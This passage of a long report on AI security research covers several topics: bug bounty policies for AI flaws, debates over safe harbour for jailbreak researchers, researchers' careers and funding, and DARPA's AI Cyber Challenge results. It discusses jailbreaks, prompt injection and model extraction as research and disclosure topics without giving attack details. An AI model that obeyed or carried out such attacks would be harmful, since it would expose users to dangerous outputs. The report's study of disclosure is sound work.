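The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 companies in that group have no reporting channel. Some are probably young firms that haven't considered the matter. A company may also fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them, as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has done. The counts are slightly inconsistent, since the proactive companies and those that reject AI reports total 53, but the team found only 48 policies that mention AI. The difference is too small to change the overall picture.

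Among companies whose policies address AI, acceptance depends on the type of flaw. Of the policies that mentioned each type, all accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, nine of ten accepted model extraction, the kind of theft that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated on OpenAI's models, and ten of 14 accepted prompt injection. Only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted hallucinations, in which a model invents facts. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. OpenAI argued that such problems are not separate faults that it can fix directly.

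Both companies have some reason to exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, which work best when an engineer can fix a specific fault and close the report. But they also forbid jailbreaking in their terms of service because it is dangerous, even though their bounty policies don't count it as a security flaw. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may therefore have broken the rules, and the company will not pay for the finding and has not promised the researcher legal protection.

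Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. By these figures, about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, offered some protection, though a clause may cover only traditional flaws.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures, all involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about them. Companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave much more attention in their policies to model theft and manipulated inputs, though each made up less than 10% of incidents.

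The mismatch is real but probably smaller than it looks. The database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's false statement than a theft that the victim dealt with quietly or never detected. A bounty is also a poor remedy for misinformation. The team recommends that companies at least track these harms through a separate channel and share data with outside researchers, which would give academics some of the evidence they now lack.

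### Payment and silence

A bounty programme gives outside researchers permission to test a system within limits the company sets. In exchange, the contract can make payment depend on confidentiality. A mild term requires the finder to wait until the company has fixed the flaw before publishing. A stricter one forbids publication without the company's consent and sets no deadline, so the company can use the reward to keep the finder silent indefinitely. A finder who publishes anyway may lose the money, the account and the programme's legal protection.

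It is hard to say how common the strict version is. Ten of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied ran private programmes, whose scope only invited researchers could see. Only 56% of the policies that mentioned AI had a section on disclosure, so many finders would have to ask when they could publish. The bounty channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all permit some public disclosure, according to the *FLARE-AI* comparison by Longpre and colleagues, but that does not establish how long a finder must wait. Contracts for deeper access raise a similar problem because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers can strongly influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

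Universities expect researchers to publish their work. A doctoral student needs publications to graduate and find a job, and other researchers need enough detail to check the results. A promise to keep the findings secret indefinitely meets neither need, even if the reward is generous. But a student can reasonably accept a fixed delay before publishing, as Nasr's team did.

The two systems also guard against different harms. Bounty rules protect the company's service and its customers during the test. University ethics review mainly protects people who take part in research, and a student who attacks a chatbot from her own account may have no participants. Security researchers therefore also have to consider the effects of publication. The ethics section of the paper by Piao and colleagues identifies the people and companies the findings could affect, even though the team only read public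 policies. Neither bounty contracts nor ethics reviews automatically cover whether the public needs to know about a flaw.

### One jailbreak, three finders

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student, a bounty hunter and an employee of the developer each find the same jailbreak in a closed chatbot. The jailbreak produces detailed answers to dangerous questions and also works on a competitor's chatbot. The developer's general safe harbour covers only traditional security flaws, but the hunter has joined a private jailbreak bounty programme that has a strict confidentiality clause.

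| Finder | Whom they may tell | When they may publish | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | Supervisor, both developers, then anyone | After a delay she chooses, usually 90 days | Losing her account; a feared lawsuit |
| Bounty hunter | The developer running the programme | When the contract or the developer allows it | Losing payment and protection |
| Employee | Colleagues responsible for security | If the employer approves | Losing the job |

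The student is the least protected, though she also has the most freedom. She reports the jailbreak to both companies and tells them when she plans to publish. If the first developer closes her account ten days later, she can still publish what she has, but she can't repeat the experiment or check whether a fix works. She may have to ask a colleague with another account to do it, which puts that person at risk too. Based on the record so far, a lawsuit is unlikely, but one threatening letter could make her or her university drop the paper.

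The bounty hunter had permission, so he has little reason to fear a legal claim if he kept to the rules. But his contract may stop him from warning the competitor, whose users are exposed to the same jailbreak. If the developer rules his finding out of scope, perhaps because the jailbreak works on only some of the test questions, he may get no money and still have to keep quiet. He should check before he starts whether the confidentiality clause covers rejected reports.

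The employee can do the most about the flaw. She can tell the security team the same day, check the logs for signs that someone has already used the jailbreak, and test a fix on the model itself. She doesn't risk losing an account, but she can't set a deadline for the repair or contact the competitor on her own authority. Publishing needs the same kind of approval that Carlini found hard to get at DeepMind.

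A good safe harbour would help the student most, because it would give her nearly the same legal protection as the bug bounty hunter without requiring her to stay silent. It would help the hunter only if it overrode his contract, and it would not help the employee at all.

### The developers' objections

Developers worry that a safe harbour would shelter people who want to misuse a model and call it research. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on people's conduct rather than their claim to be researchers. Anyone who harmed users or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it and face the same legal action as before. This defence of the legal safe harbour is convincing because courts have time to examine the evidence, and lawsuits already do little to deter criminals who hide their identity.

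The case for a technical safe harbour is less convincing, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the attack is under way. An honest researcher running the automatic attack from AISI and Oxford would trigger the same long run of blocks as a criminal. If the company waited for proof of bad faith, it would give up early suspension, one of its most useful defences.

The campaigners propose two solutions to this difficulty. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and give them access under the organisation's own key, so that the company could trace any misuse. Or the company could suspend first and offer a quick appeal, ideally with independent review. Advance approval is better for long automated tests, which a suspension would ruin. But it would make universities responsible for their researchers' conduct, and Lavinda's experience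 suggests that some would be slow to approve them. It could also exclude people like Southen, who had no university to vouch for him. An appeals process is slower but open to everyone, so companies would need to offer both.

The other objection is that publishing a flaw can harm users. Software researchers usually address this through coordinated disclosure. The campaigners adopt its custom of waiting 90 days before publishing, and want researchers to withhold details that are illegal to release. They also argue that finding flaws early prevents harm, because attackers look for them too. ChatGPT's repeated-word flaw supports this argument, since Nasr's team was not alone in finding it.

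Delaying publication is less useful when no repair is coming. If Google is right that a complete fix for jailbreaks may be impossible, users may be no safer after a 90-day delay. The researcher then has to decide how much detail the public needs. A paper can report that a jailbreak exists, how often it works and which products it affects, while leaving out the exact prompts. Other academics would find such a paper harder to check, so the researcher could share the prompts privately with a few of them. A contract that forbids any disclosure would prevent both the paper and the private sharing.

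Central reporting creates another risk, because a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports on its own servers. The researcher chooses who receives each report, but every recipient has to keep its copy safe, and sending a report to more organisations increases the chance of a leak.

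## Where security researchers train, work and get their funding

Security researchers usually learn to find flaws at a university, whether or not they stay there, so even companies with far better computers depend on universities to train their staff. University groups depend on companies for models to study, co-authors and some of their funding.

### Three careers

Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, led the work on the stronger of the two image-classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues failed to break in 2018. In 2023 he took leave from MIT to lead OpenAI's new Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could help someone cause severe harm, for instance through a cyberattack. The job let him examine models that no university had. In July 2024, less than a year after he took the job, OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. A company can give almost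 any employee a new subject that quickly, which a university can't easily do with a tenured professor.

Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers behind the 2023 jailbreaks, has taken on roles at AI companies while keeping his university post. He founded Gray Swan with Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou, two of his co-authors on the jailbreak study. The company tests AI models, sells protection for them and runs contests in which the public tries to break them. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and soon became chair of its safety and security committee, which can delay a model's release.

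This gave someone who knows how to break models power over their release, which professors rarely have. It also creates potential conflicts of interest, even if he behaves well. OpenAI has used Gray Swan's contests to test its own models. Kolter could withdraw from decisions about contracts with his company, but if the committee asks for more outside testing, the market grows for every testing firm, including his. Students might also hesitate to attack a model if their supervisor helps oversee its developer. Disclosing such posts lets readers take these incentives into account but doesn't remove them.

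Florian Tramèr has run a research group at ETH Zurich since 2022. He co-wrote the 2020 paper testing thirteen defences, the 2025 paper testing twelve, and both studies of leaks from OpenAI's models, each with co-authors from companies. These partnerships give his students experienced colleagues and sometimes a developer's cooperation. Javier Rando, who criticised routine jailbreak papers while a doctoral student in the group, later joined Anthropic. When a student leaves for a company, the group loses a trained researcher and has to train another.

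### First jobs after a doctorate

The wider figures cover AI or computing as a whole, not AI security alone. Stanford HAI's 2026 index counts 442 new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in academia, government or industry in 2024, up from 362 in 2022. Most of the growth was in academia, where the number rose from 79 to 145. The number going into industry barely changed.

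The index's charts show that the share going to industry fell from 77% to 65%, or to 63% if the total includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations. Only the number going to industry stayed flat, although one of the index's headline findings is that the share did.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates entering industry | 280 | 278 | 288 | No figure |
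| Industry's share of new AI doctorates | 77% | 72% | 65% | No figure |
| Industry's share of all new computing doctorates | 63% | 60% | 55% | 61% |

Stanford HAI says the fall challenges the idea that academia is suffering a "brain drain". The last row of the table makes this less convincing. It comes from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of the annual Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments, and follows 63 departments and schools that reported every year. Industry's share in this group fell until 2024 and then recovered most of the loss in one year. The AI figures stop in 2024, so they can't show whether industry's share of AI doctorates also recovered.

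The survey also has large gaps. Of 2,093 people who earned computing doctorates at the US departments that responded in 2025, 935 went to industry, but the departments did not know where 578 had gone. Industry's share could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 72%.

A first job in academia may not last, either. Only 17% of the assistant professors hired in 2025 came straight from a doctorate, while 38% came from postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs. Some of the people with new AI doctorates who appear to have chosen academia are probably in such posts and may still leave for a company.

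### Professors and the supply of students

Few professors resign to join companies. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* counted 267 departures from computing departments in 2025. Of those who left, 20 (7.5%) took jobs outside academia, 105 retired and 101 moved to a different university.

These figures understate the pull of industry because they have no category for leave. A professor who took leave to join a company, as Madry did, or who kept a university post while working elsewhere, might not be counted as a loss. They also leave out people who never joined a department. The most common reason departments gave for an unfilled post was that candidates had turned down their offers (45 of 98 responses), but the survey does not show how many of those candidates chose companies.

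The same departments also reported hiring 55 people from industry, more than the 20 who left academia, but most of the 55 took teaching jobs or other posts outside the tenure track. People in such posts often don't supervise doctoral students, so these hires may do little to replace departing research supervisors.

The median department awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025. At that rate, a professor who leaves ten years early trains four or five fewer researchers. Another professor may take over the students, and the department may hire a replacement, but AI security is a small specialty, so suitable supervisors may be hard to find.

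A company that hires a professor away from a university benefits immediately, while the resulting shortage of graduates appears years later and affects every employer in the field. No single company therefore has much reason to avoid hiring professors, even if all companies would be better off with more of them in universities.

The supply of students faces other threats. The departments that the Computing Research Association follows awarded a record number of computer science doctorates in 2025, but they enrolled 15% fewer new doctoral students than in 2024. About half of those doctorates went to people who were not US or Canadian residents. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates in AI-related fields to fall further because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling.

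### What the figures say about security

*Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing*, a 2025 report by the National Academies, names AI and security as the areas where companies most want people with computing doctorates. At universities, security accounted for 18% of the computer science faculty posts advertised for 2024, and AI and related fields for 21%, according to *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*. In an earlier Taulbee Survey that Inside Higher Ed summarised, 28% of new computing doctorates were in AI or machine learning, and security was the third most common specialty.

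"Security" in these counts includes work unrelated to AI, such as protecting networks. Someone who studies jailbreaks might appear under security, AI or language processing, depending on the department. The figures suggest strong competition for people who know both fields, but they don't show how many such people there are or where they work. The survey's count of departing professors isn't divided by field.

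### Pay and the right to publish

The Computing Research Association publishes median salaries for computer science professors. These are the figures for July 2025:

| Rank | Public universities | Private universities |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | $129,000 | $147,000 |
| Associate professor | $145,000 | $166,000 |
| Full professor | $201,000 | $230,000 |

There is no equally good figure for security researchers at AI companies. The offers that reach the news are extreme. Meta reportedly offered one researcher, a start-up co-founder, $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). Per year, that is about 270 times the salary of a typical full professor at a private university, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee earns.

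The essay, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, first appeared in *Nature*. It also cites studies in which company research jobs that allowed publication paid about 20% less than comparable jobs that prohibited it. At that rate, a researcher who could earn $300,000 in a job that prohibits publication would give up about $60,000 a year to take one that allows it. The essay does not give the fields these studies covered, so the pay gap may be different in AI security.

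People accept lower pay in order to publish because papers help them get their next job. A university or company that is hiring can read a candidate's papers and ask other experts about them, but it can't read a confidential report on a flaw in a former employer's model. A researcher who spends three years on secret work may therefore become much more skilled but have no work from those years to show a new employer.

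The chance to publish is part of what a company offers its researchers, so tightening its publication rules makes the job less valuable to them. The company can raise salaries to compensate, but money doesn't replace a missing publication record for someone who hopes to become a professor.

### Departures from DeepMind

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Over the past year, those who left went most often to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%). Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with DeepMind's tighter rules on publication, and Zeki's researchers suggested that those rules may have made the laboratory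 less attractive.

The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The two ratios are more than three years apart, and the *Financial Times* reported the new rules in April 2025, roughly midway between them, so the ratios alone can't show whether the decline began before or after the rules. A ratio of hires to departures can also fall because a company hires fewer people, even if departures don't increase.

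Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. DeepMind had also shifted from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini, which could have caused both the stricter rules and the departures. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether people whose papers DeepMind delayed were more likely to leave than colleagues with similar pay and skills.

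Zeki used public information about 20,900 people at ten companies and acknowledges that it may have missed some. It compiled the data in August 2026, before the last quarter in its comparison ended, and did not report security researchers separately. Carlini's departure is better evidence that the rules affected security work, because he gave them as his reason for leaving, but he is only one person.

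### Is there a brain drain?

Schneier and Sanders think academia is already losing the competition for AI researchers. They cite a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. Because the two groups differ in both experience and citations, the comparison doesn't show how much either matters alone. But it helps reconcile the essay with the AI Index, since universities can keep a growing share of new doctorates and still lose many of the best ones a few years later.

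Schneier and Sanders fear that these losses will leave fewer people to criticise companies independently or to study questions that don't promise a profit. They advise universities not to compete on salary. Instead, universities should raise pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, limit increases for star professors, protect researchers from political and corporate pressure, and reward public work such as maintaining open-source software. They also argue that paying one person a fortune is a poor use of money because teams produce most important science.

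Better pay for students would probably help AI security, because a doctoral student can do important work in the field with a few GPUs. Limiting the pay of top researchers is riskier. Carlini co-wrote all three major tests of defences, which suggests that a few people have unusual skill at this work. These people also train others, so a university that loses one over salary may also lose several future researchers.

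There is also a good case for letting academics move to companies. A researcher who joins a developer can help add defences to its closed models. Former academics at companies know which old attacks to try on a new defence. They also keep working with their former colleagues, which gives university groups some idea of the problems companies face.

Joint papers offer some evidence of this exchange. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and classified 1,919, or about 9%, as collaborations. Academics led most of them, and their content differed little from that of other papers. The share of collaborations rose from about 2018 to 2020 or 2021 and then declined.

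The study somewhat overstates the role of universities because it counted every institution other than companies as academic, including government bodies and charities. A paper with only one author could also count as a collaboration if that author was a professor with a company post. Joint papers therefore show that universities and companies work together, but not that knowledge flows equally in both directions.

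When a researcher leaves a university for a company, the public benefits most if they can still publish or return. Otherwise, the company's product may improve, but other researchers learn nothing from the work and students lose a teacher.

### Company money in university research

Companies can influence researchers who stay at universities by funding their work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data.

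| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public bodies and non-profits only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Company-funded papers were cited more, but this doesn't prove that the money made them better or more influential. Companies may choose researchers who are already successful, and they fund widely used tools that later papers have to cite. The study reports a correlation of only 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and claims that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

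Another of its comparisons is misleading. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. The citation threshold rises with the h-index, so the index grows more slowly than the number of papers. The company-funded group is by far the smallest, which alone gives it an advantage. The medians in the table are a fairer comparison, and they still favour company-funded work.

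The study also describes company-funded research as increasingly "insular", because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. But by the same measure, publicly funded papers and papers with no funding cited their own groups at rates even further above average.

None of this shows whether company money makes researchers less willing to criticise the company. Gnewuch and Ruas measured who paid for papers and who cited them, not what the papers concluded. All ten conferences were about AI or information retrieval, and none specialised in security. A better test would compare how often funded and unfunded groups report flaws in a particular company's models, and how serious those flaws are. It would also have to include abandoned projects, which are hard to find because they leave few traces.

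A grant lasts a few years, and a group that wants another may avoid embarrassing its funder even if nobody asks it to. A fellowship can have a similar effect on a student who hopes to work for the company that pays for it. Credits may make a group more dependent than money does, because another funder can replace a lost grant, but only Anthropic and those it authorises can provide access to Claude. The risk is smaller if the money comes from several companies, the award can't be withdrawn because of the research results, and the contract gives the company no right to approve papers.

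Acknowledgements also omit some financial ties, such as consulting fees and shares in a start-up. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. If most experts had worked for a major developer or taken its money, it would be hard to find independent reviewers for a paper about that developer, although a financial tie doesn't prove bias.

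### Public and philanthropic money

Public bodies and non-profits are the main alternative to company funding. In the same data, they funded more than five times as many papers as companies did. Research on the 2023 Carnegie Mellon attack received support from companies as well as from public or non-profit funders.

Public funding in the United States has become less certain. Schneier and Sanders write that American universities have suffered "massive losses of federal funding" and threats of investigation. The White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress approved a far smaller cut. There have also been increases, including a new NSF award for shared AI computing. These budgets cover research in general or AI as a whole, so they don't show how much AI security gained or lost.

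A computing award can't make up for the loss of a grant that pays students. A department that is unsure of its budget may admit fewer students even if it keeps its existing grants. Because a doctorate takes about five years, companies would notice the effect on recruitment only towards the end of the decade.

In Switzerland, public support has taken the form of an open language model, Apertus. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre built it and made its parameters, training data and development process open. Schneier and Sanders praise it as a public good that doesn't try to compete with frontier models. Researchers studying data extraction could search the training data directly, which Nasr's team could not do with ChatGPT, to see what the model had memorised and trace a leak to its source. Their results might not apply to larger commercial models.

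Philanthropists can often act faster than governments and can support people outside universities. But some of the largest donors made their money in technology, and Schneier and Sanders warn universities against turning to the same billionaires who back the big companies. A donor can also change priorities before a student finishes a degree. For a professor training security researchers, a modest five-year grant may therefore be more useful than a larger one-year grant.

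## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Governments can also pay for security research with prizes. From 2023 to 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, its civilian counterpart for health. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The prizes totaled $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024), including $8.5 million for the final in August 2025.

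DARPA ran a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the AI Cyber Challenge winning team's paper on its own entry, explains that systems in the earlier contest worked on simplified programs in an artificial environment. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software that hospitals, energy companies and other essential services depend on.

### Rules and scoring

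Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The fullest account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists' systems. They include members of three finalist teams and of the company that organised the contest, and the winning team's leader directed the study. However, they sent draft sections to all seven teams, and three confirmed them.

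The organisers chose 24 open-source projects and set 63 flaws for the systems to find. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. Some tasks covered a project's entire codebase, and others covered only a recent change to it.

The scored run lasted about 143 hours, and the systems could reach only approved internet services, such as commercial language models. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's cloud computers and $50,000 on models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 in credits to every team to help develop its system for the final.

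| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether an automated warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking everything submitted about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, an immediate submission earned the higher figure and a last-minute one the lower. The organisers also reduced a team's total on each task if many of its submissions were wrong. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit the formula

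$$M = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct and *M* is the fraction of its points the team kept. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. A team could therefore afford some wrong guesses, but not a flood of them.

The organisers scored each submission by how much of a developer's time it would save or waste. A patch was worth three times as many points as proof of a flaw, whereas academic publishing tends to favour attacks. The contest also avoided a weakness of many academic defence papers, because the teams did not choose the tests for their own work.

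The organisers used the semifinal in August 2024 to improve the rules. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had itself proved the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. In the final, the organisers checked each patch against every team's proofs.

Teams also had to agree to release their systems as open source before they could accept prizes or compete in the final, so a company could not win and keep its system proprietary.

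### How an entry worked

All seven systems used fuzzing, a long-established way of testing software. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and records the ones that make it crash. It often makes little progress when a program accepts only a strict format, such as PDF, because random changes rarely produce a valid file.

Language models helped with this by reading the code, working out the format and writing a short script that generated suitable inputs for the fuzzer. In most systems a model could also pick out suspicious code and try to construct an input that triggered the flaw. Even a failed attempt could give the fuzzer a better starting point.

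Once a system had an input that crashed the program, a model looked for the cause and drafted a patch. The system then rebuilt the program with the patch and ran the input again. All but one of the systems also ran the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the model received the error and tried again.

Team Atlanta, the winner, combined several flaw-finding programs with eight patching agents. Trail of Bits, a security company, used fixed procedures and cheaper models. Theori, another security company, relied mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

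To see what the models added, Zhang and colleagues later tested ordinary fuzzing alone on the same flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Most of these were in tasks limited to a recent code change, where a model had much less code to search.

### The August 2025 final

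Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced a total of 70 flaws and later corrected it to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. In its announcement, DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but it is a share of all 63 flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found. In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%, though under different rules and with older models.

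DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, with 12 patched.

| Team | Type | Score | Spending in the final | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Mixed | 392.8 | $103,300 | 31 |
| Trail of Bits | Industry | 219.4 | $39,600 | 19 |
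| Theori | Industry | 210.7 | $31,800 | 20 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Academic | 153.7 | $75,400 | 14 |
| Shellphish | Academic | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Academic | 105.0 | $39,800 | 3 |
| Lacrosse | Industry | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues assigned the types, and the last column is calculated from their figures for submissions and accuracy. Team Atlanta, which won $4 million, brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Trail of Bits (2025) won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

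The ranking reflects reliability at least as much as skill at finding flaws. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through, probably in part because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory early and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software. Theori would have come second without its penalty for wrong submissions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

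DARPA's most quoted figure, an average cost of $152 per task, is harder to interpret. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines it as the cost per successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle and gives total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues' table of submissions, which leaves out duplicates, contains only about 430 correct ones, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

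The cost per correct patch is more useful to software maintainers. Theori spent about $1,600 per correct patch and Team Atlanta about $3,300, including the cost of finding the flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years of work that went into building the systems.

### Can universities compete?

The contest gave university teams computing power, access to commercial models and prize money for defence. With this support, a team led by Georgia Tech professor Taesoo Kim scored almost 80% more than an established security company. This is good evidence that academics can lead a large engineering project in this field when someone else pays for the equipment.

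The competition is weaker evidence about universities on their own. Team Atlanta included Samsung's researchers, and the results don't show how much each partner contributed. The three purely academic teams finished fourth, fifth and sixth, behind two companies and ahead of another. With only seven teams and so many breakdowns, that order could easily have been different.

The companies that build frontier models also didn't compete. They supplied the models, and about 94% of the teams' model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The contest therefore tested whether academics could use commercial models as well as security companies could. It provides little evidence of how academics would fare against the models' developers.

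The rules encouraged some of this dependence on commercial models. Two teams adapted open-weight models, but only one used them in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that adapting a model was costly and uncertain, while the leading commercial models were safer. They suggest a separate track for open models, which would show how much a team loses by not using a commercial supplier.

Most teams were limited more by engineering than by computing power. None used its full allowance for either cloud computers or models. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this may be because systems that kept running had more time both to spend money and to earn points. Failures such as a program filling its disk decided several places in the final, yet doctoral students get little academic credit for preventing them. The prize gave students and professors a reason to do this work.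 Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of 2026, to allow simpler systems, which could make the engineering easier for small groups.

### What happened to the released systems

All seven teams released their code, but few people outside the teams could run it. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines. Each system's parts were also so tightly integrated that nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent.

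The paper's first version, in March 2026, called all seven systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams. This was too strong, because the paper's own comparison showed that four teams had released a version or instructions for running their system locally. The conference version by Chin and colleagues in August narrowed the claim to "the majority" of the systems. Chin's 2026 slides, *OSS-CRS*, list two of the seven projects as archived, three as inactive and two as active.

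DARPA required teams to publish their code but not to maintain it, and the scoring did not reward them for making it cheap or easy to install. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million, less than 5% of the prize money, for teams to integrate their technology into real software. A later contest could hold back part of each prize until people outside the team are using the system.

Team Atlanta has tried to solve the problem with OSS-CRS, a common framework for running such systems on an ordinary computer. Adapting each part of its own entry took between one day and just over four days of work. The team then ran it on eight open-source projects, limiting each run to 24 hours and $50 in model costs, and found ten previously unknown flaws. When the team published the results, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one, and not yet responded to the other six.

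*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the total had reached 25 flaws in 16 projects by April 2026. By then, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, had accepted the framework as an early-stage project. Georgia Tech (2026) expects this to bring closer contact with maintainers.

Maintainers have reasons to be cautious. Chin and colleagues report that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed its bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Developers of FFmpeg, a video program, complained that Google reported flaws without supplying patches. The contest's emphasis on proofs and patches addresses both complaints if the patches are correct.

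Many patches that pass automated tests are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested two general patching agents on software flaws from the contest and manually checked the patches that passed every automated test. They judged 38% of these patches from one agent and 46% from the other to be wrong. For two of the more accurate contest systems, Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits', the figures were 16% and 21%. A typical bad patch stops an endless loop after a fixed number of steps but leaves the underlying mistake in place. The systems therefore still need human help, which the contest prohibited, and OpenSSF plans to have people check reports and patches before maintainers receive them.

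Trail of Bits has taken a similar approach with OpenAI. In June 2026 the two companies and others launched Patch the Planet, which pays researchers to help open-source projects fix flaws. More than 30 projects had signed up, including curl and Python, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. By 25 October the programme had recorded 1,995 findings in 68 projects and produced 679 patches, of which 466 were accepted, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Trail of Bits examined more than 130 of its changes and found that they had introduced 21 new problems, though none broke a security protection.

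These maintainers are accepting patches that engineers have checked, from a programme that uses OpenAI's tools, rather than running the contest systems on their own code. The public record contains many more examples of accepted fixes than of maintainers who routinely use one of the seven systems.

Several members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft, which used what they had learned in the contest to build a commercial flaw-finding system called MDASH, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). In May 2026 Microsoft was offering it to customers as a private preview. Kim became a vice-president there and is on leave from his Georgia Tech professorship, according to Microsoft's *Taesoo Kim posts*. He told Microsoft in an interview that after the win "we thought about which company to join". DARPA's rule guarantees that anyone can study the system that won in 2025, but it doesn't cover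 what the same people have built since.

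## Claude Mythos Preview and access limited to selected organisations

DARPA required its finalists to publish their flaw-finding systems, whereas Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access so that these organisations could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

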